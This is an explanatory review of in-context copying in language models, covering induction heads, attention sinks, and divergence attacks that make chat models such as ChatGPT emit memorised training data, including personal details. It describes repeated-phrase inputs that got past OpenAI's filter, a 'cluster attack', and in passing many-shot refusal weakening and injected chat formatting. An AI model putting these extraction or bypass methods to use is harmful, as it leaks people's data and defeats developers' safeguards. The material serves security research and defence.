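# In-context copying as an attack surface for language models

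## How a language model copies from its own context

In-context copying is the tendency of a language model to repeat words and patterns from its input. Much of what makes these models useful depends on it. Without copying, a model would lose a character's name halfway through a story or misquote a contract it had been given. Outsiders can also exploit this tendency. Attackers have made models emit passages of their training data by asking them to repeat one word over and over, and have weakened trained refusals by filling the input with examples of compliance. They have also planted false examples to draw out false answers, and imitated the format of a chat inside a web page so that a model follows instructions its user never gave. These attacks use only text, and they all appear to exploit copying. Experiments are needed to test whether copying causes each of them, and interpreting those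 experiments requires knowing how copying works inside a model.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model operates on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The whole sequence, including the model's output so far, is called the context. At this level, text that a stranger pasted in and text that the model just produced are the same kind of input, since both are earlier tokens. Chat products mark who wrote each part, but those marks are also tokens.

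Almost all current language models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described their inner workings in terms that most later studies of copying adopted. Each position in the text has a vector, called the residual stream, with hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector begins as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it back in, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. Because the vector has so many dimensions, layers can add results in different directions without interfering with each other. A final matrix converts the last version of the vector into logits.

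A layer contains two kinds of component. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position on its own. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and nothing else in the network does, so all copying from the context has to pass through them. For a head at position $i$,

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)},\qquad \text{output}_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j .$$

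Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$. Learned matrices map the residual stream to shorter vectors, namely the query $q_i=W_Qx_i$, the key $k_j=W_Kx_j$ and the value $v_j=W_Vx_j$. Each query and key has $d$ entries. The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ is large when the query and key point in similar directions. The softmax (the exponentiation and division) turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. $W_O$ converts the weighted average of the values back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. The sums stop at $i$ because no position receives information from later text.

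The exponential makes attention selective. If one of ten positions has a scaled score of 5 and the rest have 0, that position gets 94% of the weight. Among a thousand positions, a single position with a score of 5 gets only 13%, but fifty such positions get 89% in total. Repetition alone can therefore attract attention. Because the weights must sum to one, a head must assign weight even when it finds no match. The copying heads that Elhage and colleagues studied put it on the first token, a position that later work calls an attention sink.

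The formula also has two parts. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where a head attends, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it moves from there. A copying mechanism must attend to the right position and move the right information.

### The induction circuit

Suppose the context is A B C D A, where each letter stands for a token. The natural guess for the next token is B, because B followed A earlier. A single attention head with only the tokens themselves as input cannot use this pattern to predict B. The score it gives to position 2 depends only on the A at position 5 and the B at position 2, and neither contains information about which token came before the B.

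Two attention heads in different layers can copy a token from earlier in the context. Suppose a sequence begins with A B, and A appears again at position 5. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and adds that token's identity to the residual stream at the current position. Position 2 then holds "the token here is B" and, in separate directions, "the token before was A". In the later layer, an induction head forms its query from the current token, the A at position 5, and its keys from the directions that the previous-token head wrote to. The query matches the key at position 2, so position 2 gets most of the attention weight. The value matrix then extracts "the token here is B", and the head's output raises the logit of B.

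If the model samples B, the context becomes A B C D A B. The same circuit then matches the new B to position 3 and raises the logit of C, so one repeated token is enough to start the model copying a whole passage.

Elhage and colleagues worked this out from the weights of a model with two layers and no MLP blocks. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied an even simpler two-layer transformer. They proved that, under idealised assumptions about the data and the starting weights, training can move the weights along only 19 directions. Three of these ended up large, and they correspond to the steps above: attend to the previous item, match on it, and output the item at the matching position. When the researchers froze the other 16 at zero, the circuit still formed, and did so slightly sooner.

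*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found signs of a different wiring in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which the earlier head fetches the position of the previous A and the induction head attends one step past it. In both versions, the rule works for any A and B, regardless of whether the copied text is true, safe or written by someone with authority.

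Language models learn to copy from their context without being designed to, because ordinary text repeats itself and using the repetition improves their predictions. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how repetition affects induction heads, the attention heads that do this copying, by selecting training text with fewer repeated token pairs. The heads were weaker, and they did not form at all when only 30% of the text chunks contained a repeated pair.

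### Measuring copying with random tokens

Tracing the circuits in a large model is hard, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on a standard test. The test input is a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Grammar and common phrases don't help the model predict random tokens, and neither does memory, because the sequence almost certainly never appeared in training. The model therefore can't predict the first copy, and it can predict the second only by using the first.

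The prefix-matching score records where a head attends during the repeat. For $n$ random tokens given twice, Aoyama and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{PS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}A_{i,\;i-n+1}.$$

The earlier occurrence of token $i$ is at position $i-n$, so the token that followed it is at position $i-n+1$. A perfect head scores 1. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested eight small open models and found that the best head in each scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

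The copying score measures the other half of the formula, which is whether a head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues convert the head's output directly into logits, keep only the above-average ones, and compute the attended token's share of the total increase. They rescale the result so that 1 means the head raises only the attended token's logit and −1 means it raises only the logits of other tokens.

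A head can score well on copying and badly on prefix matching, or the reverse. In a one-layer model, which cannot form the induction circuit, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of 12 heads copied whatever they attended to. That is one reason why *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) treats prefix matching alone as the reliable sign of an induction head. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), however, found that a probe based only on prefix matching did worse at identifying the training examples that build induction heads. Prefix matching seems to be enough to find the heads, but it does not show what a head then does to the output.

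### How far the evidence goes

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from one layer up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning, a model's improvement from its context without any change to its weights, as the difference in prediction loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, which makes the later token roughly 1.5 times as probable as the earlier one. The jump happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared during the same period. One-layer models showed neither change. The new ability also made models worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage from *Harry Potter* where "Mrs Dursley" had already appeared twice.

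To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only appear alongside it, the team changed the architecture so that each token's key could mix in the previous token's key, which removes the need for a previous-token head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper ones acquired it earlier. The team also ablated heads, setting one head's contribution to zero and measuring the effect. In small attention-only models, nearly all of the in-context learning came from the induction heads. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a finer test on two-layer models. Replacing the real previous-token head's attention with an idealised pattern recovered 99% of the loss difference that ablation caused, and a simple induction rule recovered about 65%.

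Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the large models, so they rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as only correlational. They rated their evidence for small attention-only models as strong and causal. People often cite the paper as if it had settled the question for large models too.

Later ablations in larger models seem to contradict this. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, gave Llama-3-8B ten labelled examples and asked it whether a new string of letters followed a repeating pattern. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 59.7% when they ablated the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, and to 85.9% when they ablated the same number of random heads. Guessing would give 50%. Blocking only the induction pattern of attention in the high-scoring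 heads lowered accuracy nearly as much as ablating them entirely.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a set of examples shares (such as translating a word) rather than any token in them. Few heads are of both kinds, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. When the researchers left the top function-vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy on natural-language tasks about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy a lot. On the loss measure used by Olsson and colleagues, ablating induction heads did more harm than ablating function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the gap shrank with scale.

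These results can be reconciled. Crosbie and Shutova did not separate heads that play both roles, and their test used arbitrary labels and artificial patterns, which favour matching over knowledge of the task. Induction heads seem to matter a great deal for repeating and matching surface patterns, and much less for working out the task from examples. The largest model in either study has 20 billion parameters, so applying this conclusion to frontier models is an extrapolation.

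### Copying, completing a pattern, remembering

Several processes can produce output that looks copied, and an attack may use one without the others. In verbatim copying, the model repeats tokens that are in the context. In pattern completion, the model takes a form from the context and fills it with new content. In recall of memorised text, the model reproduces training text that is stored in its weights and need not appear in the context.

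The same attention head can do both verbatim copying and pattern completion. Olsson and colleagues examined a head in their 40-layer model that copied random strings. When given lines built from four templates, each with its own label, the same head put about 65% of its attention on labels from the correct template. Another head passed the prefix-matching test with a score of 0.85 and helped to translate between English, French and German, but its copying score was only 0.20. Such heads can match items that are similar in meaning rather than identical.

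Copying and composition are easier to tell apart by a model's behaviour. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with invented words. A prompt defines one ending for "big", one for "many" and so on, shows three of the four combinations, and asks for the missing one. Combining the definitions gives the correct answer, while reusing the endings of the nearest example gives a different one. Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one and three fell between. Size did not determine which answer a model preferred, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not. The researchers also trained the copy-favouring heads in one small model to ignore the nearest example's ending, but the model still never produced the correct form.

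When a model that has seen a hundred examples of compliance answers a dangerous question that isn't among them, no attention head can have copied the answer. The context can supply the pattern of answering, but the substance has to come from the weights. Copying also differs from recall, in which the model reproduces text it memorised in training. Deleting the suspected source from the context helps to tell the two apart, because copied text should then disappear, while memorised text can remain. The test is imperfect because words in the context can cue a recollection, and because a memorised line, once the model has produced it, is in the context and can be copied.

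### Refusal, and what an attacker controls

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further on demonstrations and ratings of good conduct until certain requests make the opening words of a refusal very probable. Companies may add separate filters around the model, but inside it, refusal is a tendency that competes in the logits with other tendencies, including the tendency to continue patterns in the context. If the logit for the first token of a refusal is 3 higher than the logit for the first token of a compliant answer, the odds favour refusal by about 20 to 1. If something in the context then raises the compliant token's logit by 4, the model's weights stay the same but the odds favour compliance by nearly 3 to 1.

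An attacker who controls only the context can choose tokens but cannot retrain the model or switch off a head. Each token supplies a key and a value at its position, so the attacker can influence how many matches later queries find and what the heads retrieve from them. Olsson and colleagues noted in 2022 that a model's behaviour can in this sense change during use, and that the result could be "a surprising and unwanted off-distribution generalization". Someone typing into a chat window can fill most of the context, while someone who plants text in a web page controls only the part that the page occupies, with the developer's instructions and the user's request around it.

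## Repeating one word until training data comes out

In July 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it would repeat the word several hundred times and then switch to unrelated text. Most of that text was nonsense, but some of it matched web pages word for word, and one response ended in a real person's email signature with their contact details. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), they called the switch "divergence" and the technique a divergence attack.

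The attack begins with the model repeatedly copying a word from its context. The model must then be recalling the leaked passage from its training data, because the attacker typed only the one word and the passage was nowhere in the context. People could measure how much text leaks before anyone could explain how copying leads to recall inside the model.

### What counts as memorised

Let $X$ be a model's training data and $\text{Gen}(p)$ the text the model produces from a prompt $p$. A passage $x$ in $X$ is *extractably memorised* if an attacker who cannot see $X$ can construct a prompt $p$ such that $\text{Gen}(p)=x$. It is *discoverably memorised* if $\text{Gen}(p)=x$ when $p$ is the beginning of a training document and $x$ is its continuation. Testing for discoverable memorisation requires access to $X$.

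The two overlap only partly. Nasr and colleagues compared them on about 16,600 training passages for GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data. The discoverable test found 30.1% of the passages. Prompting with random snippets of web text, which needs no access to the training data, extracted 14.5% after several hundred billion tokens of output. This attack recovered just over a third of the discoverable passages, along with 618 that the discoverable test missed.

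For both measures, the researchers counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. To choose that length, they compared the training sets with news articles written after those sets were complete. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that figure to be safe.

### What $200 bought

The standard way to extract training data from a base model, one trained only to predict text, is to give it a few words from the web and let it continue. This doesn't work well on a chat model, which treats the words as a message and replies to them. When the researchers tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they tested as ChatGPT, only 0.02% of 50 million output tokens belonged to a memorised passage. The figure was 0.85% for a related model trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations. Either the chat model had memorised much less,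 or its chat training kept it from outputting what it had memorised.

The divergence attack supported the second explanation. It raised the rate of memorised output about 150-fold, to roughly 3% of tokens. For $200 of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 unique memorised passages. The conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), puts the count at 27,171, or less than a cent each. Several hundred were over 1,000 characters long, and the longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000. The recovered text included all of Poe's "The Raven", an abstract from a *Nature* paper, a bitcoin address and a lot of JavaScript. In a sample of 15,000 outputs from the 2023 work, 16.9% contained personal information that the researchers could also find on the web.

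The model emitted over 93% of the recovered strings only once, which suggests that many more remained. A standard statistical estimate gave at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, but Nasr and colleagues advised against relying on it because their sample was far too small. They guessed that the total was hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text, by assuming that ChatGPT would keep producing new passages at the rate they had seen in GPT-Neo, but nobody outside OpenAI could check this guess.

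A follow-up test showed more directly that chat training had been hiding memorised text. The researchers took the 1,000 longest strings they had extracted from the chat model, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. It completed 3.5% of them exactly, while its sibling without chat training completed 75%. A developer who had run only this kind of test on the chat model would have wrongly concluded that it had memorised very little.

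### Checking the output against the web

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so nobody outside the company could look the passages up. The team built a substitute by combining four large public collections of training text into a 9-terabyte corpus. They indexed it with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. A program can then find any string by binary search, as a person finds a word in a dictionary. The index took up 45 terabytes. Building it and running all the searches for the 2023 work took three weeks on a machine with 176 processor cores and 1.4 terabytes of memory, and cost more than querying ChatGPT.

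When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 nearly word for word on web pages, while the corpus contained only 70. The rates from automatic matching against the corpus are therefore lower bounds, and the true rates may be about twice as high.

The matches also overstate memorisation, though this error is smaller than the undercount. Some were alphabetical lists of countries or sequences of dates, which a model could produce from general knowledge without having memorised a particular page. The researchers filtered out strings with little variety, such as runs of numbers, but an alphabetical list of countries would pass that filter. A model would be very unlikely to produce a bitcoin address from general knowledge, because the address is a random string.

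An attacker who has no such corpus can still estimate which output is memorised. Memorised text tends to be far more probable under the model than its complexity would suggest, so Nasr and colleagues calculated the ratio between each passage's improbability under the model and its size after ordinary file compression. They reported that this ratio separated memorised from invented text with high precision. Proving that a passage came from a particular source still requires a lookup.

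### Some words worked far better than others

Asking ChatGPT to repeat "company" made it emit training data over 164 times as often as asking it to repeat "know". Single letters ranked near both the top and the bottom, so neither length nor meaning predicts the result in any obvious way. The difference came partly from how often each word made the model diverge and partly from how much memorised text it then produced.

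The choice of word also influenced what text came out. Repeating "book" and "poem" produced passages from novels and complete poems, and repeating obscene words produced pornographic text.

In these experiments, only single-token words made the model switch to other text. When asked to repeat a word of two or more tokens, it either kept repeating the word or declined. OpenAI's first defence closely matched this finding, which turned out to be a weakness.

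### OpenAI blocks the request

The researchers found the flaw on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and published in November, after the customary 90-day disclosure period. Several other people noticed the same behaviour in early August without realising that the text was training data. Engineers at Dropbox, which was building products on OpenAI's models, had found in April that long runs of repeated characters could make a model ignore its instructions and produce irrelevant answers.

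Around the time of publication, OpenAI began refusing prompts that repeated one token many times. ChatGPT also began flagging requests to repeat a word forever as a breach of its terms, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. That December, Chakravarti (2023) pointed out in *ChatGPT will take serious offense if you ask it to repeat a word* that the written rules did not prohibit such requests. A reporter's test of GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's cloud service, described in The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, suggested that the fix did not yet cover every way to access the model.

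Dropbox soon found a larger gap in the filter. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, filled the prompt with a repeated phrase of more than one token, which the filter did not block. GPT-3.5 responded with over 100 tokens of software documentation, and GPT-4 with a passage that closely followed a published translation of Genesis. The conflict with the single-token finding is less direct than it seems, because Nasr and colleagues had asked the model to do the repeating, whereas Dropbox supplied thousands of repetitions in the input. The result does show that GPT-4 could leak in this way, although the original attack had failed on it. Breitenbach and Wood showed individual cases and did not measure how often the attack succeeds.

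Dropbox reported the gap on 24 January 2024, and by 29 January the filter blocked repeated phrases too. Both fixes filtered the prompt and left the model unchanged. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the discoverers' web post, distinguishes patching an exploit, meaning one way of attacking, from fixing the vulnerability behind it. Here the vulnerability was that the model had memorised the text and could be made to output it, which filtering repeated input does not change.

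### Divergence is common, leaks are rare

News reports and even technical summaries often confuse how often a model stops repeating the word with how much of the text it writes next is memorised. Pythia 1.4B, one of 12 open models in the 2025 version, stopped repeating in 85.3% of cases but produced memorised text in under 0.05%.

The expected yield of an attack depends on both:

$$\text{memorised tokens per prompt} = d \times L \times m$$

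Here $d$ is the share of prompts that make the model diverge, $L$ is the average number of tokens it writes after diverging, and $m$ is the share of those tokens that belong to memorised passages.

Nasr and colleagues reported that 44% of 3,750 responses from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged, and that 0.35% of the tokens in those diverged responses were memorised. The attack therefore extracts data much less often than the 44% might suggest. For example, if each diverged response ran for 1,000 tokens, 1,000 prompts would give 440 diverged responses containing 440,000 tokens, of which 1,540 would be memorised. Since a passage must have at least 50 tokens to count, the 440 diverged responses would contain at most 30 memorised passages.

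Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives results for the same kind of test. Google sent 3,750 prompts, 30 for each of 125 single-token characters. Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59% of the time, and the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite about 69%. When a model didn't diverge, it often refused to repeat the character or misunderstood the request. Google classed roughly 0.2% of the text from diverged responses as memorised, and much of that was boilerplate code or web content.

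| Model | Responses that diverged | Memorised | What the memorised figure is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not given | about 3% | tokens produced under the attack |
| Pythia 1.4B | 85.3% | under 0.05% | cases tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 0.35% | tokens in diverged responses |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | about 69% | about 0.2% | diverged responses, or the text in them |
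| Gemini 2.5 | about 59% | about 0.2% | diverged responses, or the text in them |

The last column matters because Google's 0.2% could be a share of tokens or of responses. Google describes counting how many diverged outputs match training data, but reports the result as a rate of "text emitted". If the 0.2% is a share of tokens, the same illustrative 1,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 would produce about 1,180 memorised tokens, or at most 23 passages. If it is a share of responses, only about one response to those prompts would contain anything memorised, and about four in the whole test of 3,750.

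On either reading, the newer models diverged more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro without leaking more. The fall from 0.35% to 0.2% does not establish an improvement, because the Gemini 1.5 Pro leaks came from just 23 training documents, so a few passages more or fewer would shift the rate noticeably. The two figures also may not count the same thing. Google tested only 125 characters, so it never tried ordinary words such as "company", which had drawn the most training data out of ChatGPT.

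It is still unclear why GPT-3.5 leaked so much more than the other models. Nasr and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trained it on the same data many times. They tested this idea on models that another group had trained with between 1 and 44 passes through their data, and found that they could extract more of the data from models trained with more passes. That makes the explanation plausible, but OpenAI has not published the details that would confirm it.

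Google's report also gives a reason to expect less leakage from newer Gemini models. In a discoverable test on over 700,000 training documents, the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models reproduced long passages far less often than Google's earlier models, and Google detected no personal information in what they reproduced. This is good evidence of progress if the test measures what the weights contain. The 3.5% result for ChatGPT is a reason for some caution, because the same kind of test missed almost everything in that case.

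### What the attack is worth beside other methods

The attack's price alone made it much less useful on Gemini 1.5 Pro than on ChatGPT. Nasr and colleagues spent $113 on queries to recover text from 23 documents, or nearly $5 per document, compared with less than a cent per passage on ChatGPT. Several passages can come from one document, but not enough to close a gap of several hundredfold. An attacker would also have to separate the memorised text from a lot of nonsense, and can't choose which text comes out. The method mostly returns boilerplate, so it would be of very little use to someone looking for a particular book or person's address.

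Base models can produce memorised text without being asked to repeat a word. Given five random tokens from Wikipedia, the base version of Llama 2 70B produced memorised text in 9.6% of its responses, while the chat version produced none in 1,000 attempts. Much of the divergence attack's effect on ChatGPT was to restore some of this base-model behaviour.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small set of examples, does the same thing more thoroughly. Nasr and colleagues spent $3 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on 1,000 documents, each paired with its own first few words, so that the model learned to continue text again instead of chatting. When the documents came from a public collection, 4.3% of the tokens in the model's later output were memorised. When they were strings that the divergence attack had extracted, 16.9% were memorised, and nearly a quarter of responses contained a memorised passage.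 These counts exclude text from the fine-tuning examples. The method also worked on GPT-4, and it let the researchers target specific documents, including *New York Times* articles. It requires permission to change the model's weights, which OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service provides.

In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) judged repetition an unreliable way to extract training data, even with full access to the model. They tested 500 repetition prompts on Llama 2 70B. The model diverged on 78% of them, but very few of those led to memorised text. The researchers then used the model's weights to search for token sequences that make its next-token prediction as uncertain as possible. With these prompts they reported verbatim extraction rates of up to 22.2% on the same model, without using any of its training data. The prompts contain no long run of a repeated word, so a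 filter like OpenAI's would not catch them.

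## Why repetition breaks the model, and the patch that followed

Nasr and colleagues found that once the version of GPT-3.5 trained to follow instructions had written a one-token word about 250 times, the probability of writing it again fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, the probability stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats. An induction head working normally can't cause the drop. Every earlier copy of the word is followed by another copy, so the head finds a match at each one and raises the word's logit, which should make a longer run easier to continue. Divergence is therefore a failure of copying.

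Nasr and colleagues guessed that a long run of repeated tokens acts like the marker that separates documents in training data. Models learn to disregard everything before that marker, and OpenAI prevents users from inserting it. In LLaMA 7B, the last-layer queries at repeated tokens soon resembled the query at the beginning-of-sequence token, a special token that many models place before the text. This did not happen with ordinary text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues traced the resemblance to particular heads and neurons in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025). Their explanation starts from attention sinks.

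### Attention sinks

Researchers encountered attention sinks while trying to let models process endless text efficiently. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how Xiao and colleagues kept only the most recent tokens in memory, and the model's predictions became drastically worse once the first few tokens dropped out. Keeping four of those first tokens fixed the problem, although they carried almost no meaning. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets more attention than any other in 98% of heads.

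The usual explanation is that a head must assign its attention somewhere even when nothing matches, and a sink is a harmless place to put it. Two findings in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) support this. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vectors are unusually short, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream. No sinks formed when the team trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one.

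The first token attracts attention because its residual stream vector develops a few enormous entries. From about the second layer on, they make it far longer than any other token's vector. The model rescales each vector to a standard size before computing queries, keys and values. This removes the extra length, but the enormous entries still dominate, so the vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the first token is. Heads can then learn queries that line up with the key this direction produces. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that sinks appear in the layers after the one that enlarges the first token's vector. It attributes sinks to this enlargement rather than to the rule that attention weights sum to one.

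### How a model recognises its first token

A beginning-of-sequence token could label position 1, but attention sinks also form there when the sequence starts with an ordinary word. The LLaMA models have no other position label, because their position encoding adds nothing to the residual stream. It only rotates queries and keys so that attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. Yona and colleagues worked out how Llama 2 7B identifies the first token without such a label.

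In the first attention layer, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so the heads attend less to the current token than to any other. The first token has nothing before it, so it must put all its weight on itself. Its attention output is therefore its own value vector, while every later token's output is a mixture of several value vectors. The two kinds of output fall into separate regions, and a single neuron in the first MLP block separates them perfectly. (A neuron is a unit of an MLP block that computes a number from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, back to it.) In the next layer, one or two "sink neurons" respond to this difference by adding a very large vector at the first position. Heads in later layers then attend to that position.

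This method has a flaw, because the first layer detects only that its attention output is unmixed. A run of identical tokens produces an unmixed output too. Averaging copies of one value vector $v$ gives back $v$, whatever the weights are:

$$\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,v = v\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}=v .$$

Gu and colleagues proved that in models with this kind of position encoding, if the context consists of one token repeated, every position has the same vector in every layer. Every position therefore gets the enormous entries that normally belong to the first token, and the attention that would have gone to one sink spreads over the whole run. On ordinary text, 92% of heads in Llama 2 7B gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average, but on a repeated token none did. GPT-2 XL adds a different learned vector to the input at each position, so repeated tokens don't have identical vectors,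 and 62% of its heads kept their sink.

### Diluting the prompt

A real attack also contains an instruction, and usually a beginning-of-sequence token, so the context is never just one token. Yona and colleagues analyzed a context of $k$ fixed prefix tokens followed by $n$ copies of a token $x$. They proved that as $n$ grows without limit, the vector that the transformer computes at the last copy converges to the one it would compute if $x$ were the entire context. In that limit, neither the instruction nor the number of copies already written influences the next token, and the model behaves as if its induction heads had nothing to copy.

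The proof for a single layer is short. If the scaled attention scores differ by at most $\delta$, no position can get a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$, so the whole prefix gets at most $ke^{\delta}/n$. With $r$ as the length of the longest value vector, the distance between the two attention outputs is at most

$$\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n},$$

which shrinks towards zero. For deeper models, the proof chains the layers together, using the fact that a small change in a layer's input can cause only a proportionally small change in its output. As published, this step follows only the last token, although later layers also read the earliest copies, where the prefix still has some influence. The same dilution fills the gap. For any chosen tolerance, only a fixed number of early copies differ by more than that, and their share of the attention also shrinks as the run grows.

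Suppose the prefix has five tokens, the run has 1,000 and all scores are equal. The prefix then gets 5/1,005 of the attention, or about 0.5%. If each prefix token has a score that is higher by $s$, its share becomes

$$\frac{5e^{s}}{5e^{s}+1000}.$$

An advantage of 2 raises the share to 3.6%, and an advantage of 5 raises it to 43%. At that level, getting back to 0.5% would take about 148,000 copies, far more than fit in the context windows of the models in this study. The theorem therefore guarantees that the prefix fades eventually, but not that it fades within a usable context. The first-layer heads in Llama 2 favour tokens that differ from the current one, which gives the prefix an advantage and probably helps explain why a few dozen repeats aren't enough.

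Yona and colleagues put a short prefix before 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla" and compared the first attention layer's output with its output for the word alone. By the end of the 500 copies, the two outputs had become very close.

### Which models, and how many repeats

Yona and colleagues found sink neurons in four models and recorded how many repeats it took to create new sinks in each.

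| Model | Repeats needed | Layer (counting from 0) | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 2 | 7003 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 1 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 1 | 7310, 8572 |

To find the neurons, the researchers ranked those in an early MLP block by the size of the vector each adds at the beginning-of-sequence token. Ablating the top candidates greatly reduced the size of the vectors at both the first token and the repeated tokens in all four models, which is good causal evidence that the same few neurons enlarge both. The evidence on attention is observational. In the middle layers of Llama 2, repeated tokens drew about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence.

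The words "Another", "bit" and "dust" were exceptions, and repeating them never produced sinks in Llama 2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the run it requires may be much longer than the model's context window. Still, the researchers could not explain why these words differ. They also found that the behaviour of the first attention layer was specific to Llama 2. The other models have sink neurons too, but how they recognise a first token is less clear.

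### An attack that needs no repetition

If the first layer responds to unmixed output, different tokens that the layer treats alike should also activate the sink neurons. Yona and colleagues found that for many tokens in Llama 2, the output of a single first-layer head can separate first tokens from later ones, and that different heads do this for different groups of tokens. They built inputs from tokens within one group and called this a "cluster attack".

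Two tokens were enough to produce vectors as long as those normally seen only for the beginning-of-sequence token. After the sink layer, the vectors had lengths of 18.4 and 16.5 in one pair, and 19.0 and 14.3 in another. If each pair was the entire input, as the description suggests, the first token's vector would have been long anyway, so only the second token's length is evidence of the effect. A filter that looks for repeated tokens would not catch inputs like these.

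The researchers measured only the size of the vectors. They did not test how often a cluster input makes a model abandon its instructions, and they gave no success rate for extracting training data because leaks are hard to verify. So far, cluster inputs have been shown to create sinks but not to steal data.

The cluster result may also apply to the repeated phrases that Dropbox's engineers used to get past OpenAI's filter. The theorem covers a single repeated token. A phrase of several tokens produces a mixed average however often it is repeated, which fits the finding that GPT-3.5 could repeat two- and three-token words for thousands of rounds. But Dropbox's phrases still made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge. Perhaps the first layer of those models treated the tokens in each phrase alike, or perhaps long repetitive input breaks a model in more than one way. Researchers outside OpenAI can't check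 either explanation because they don't have the models' weights.

### The patch

Since one or two neurons create the sinks, Yona and colleagues could stop new sinks from forming by controlling a single neuron. The patched model stores that neuron's value at the prompt's second token, where there is normally no sink, and overwrites the neuron's output with this value at every later position, including those of generated tokens. The first token keeps its sink, which the model needs for fluent text, and no other position can acquire one through that neuron.

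The team tested three models before and after patching, using five standard tests. MMLU consists of exam questions, and ARC consists of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and WinoGrande tests whether the model can identify what a pronoun refers to. The table gives the change in score in percentage points.

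| Test | LLaMA-1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

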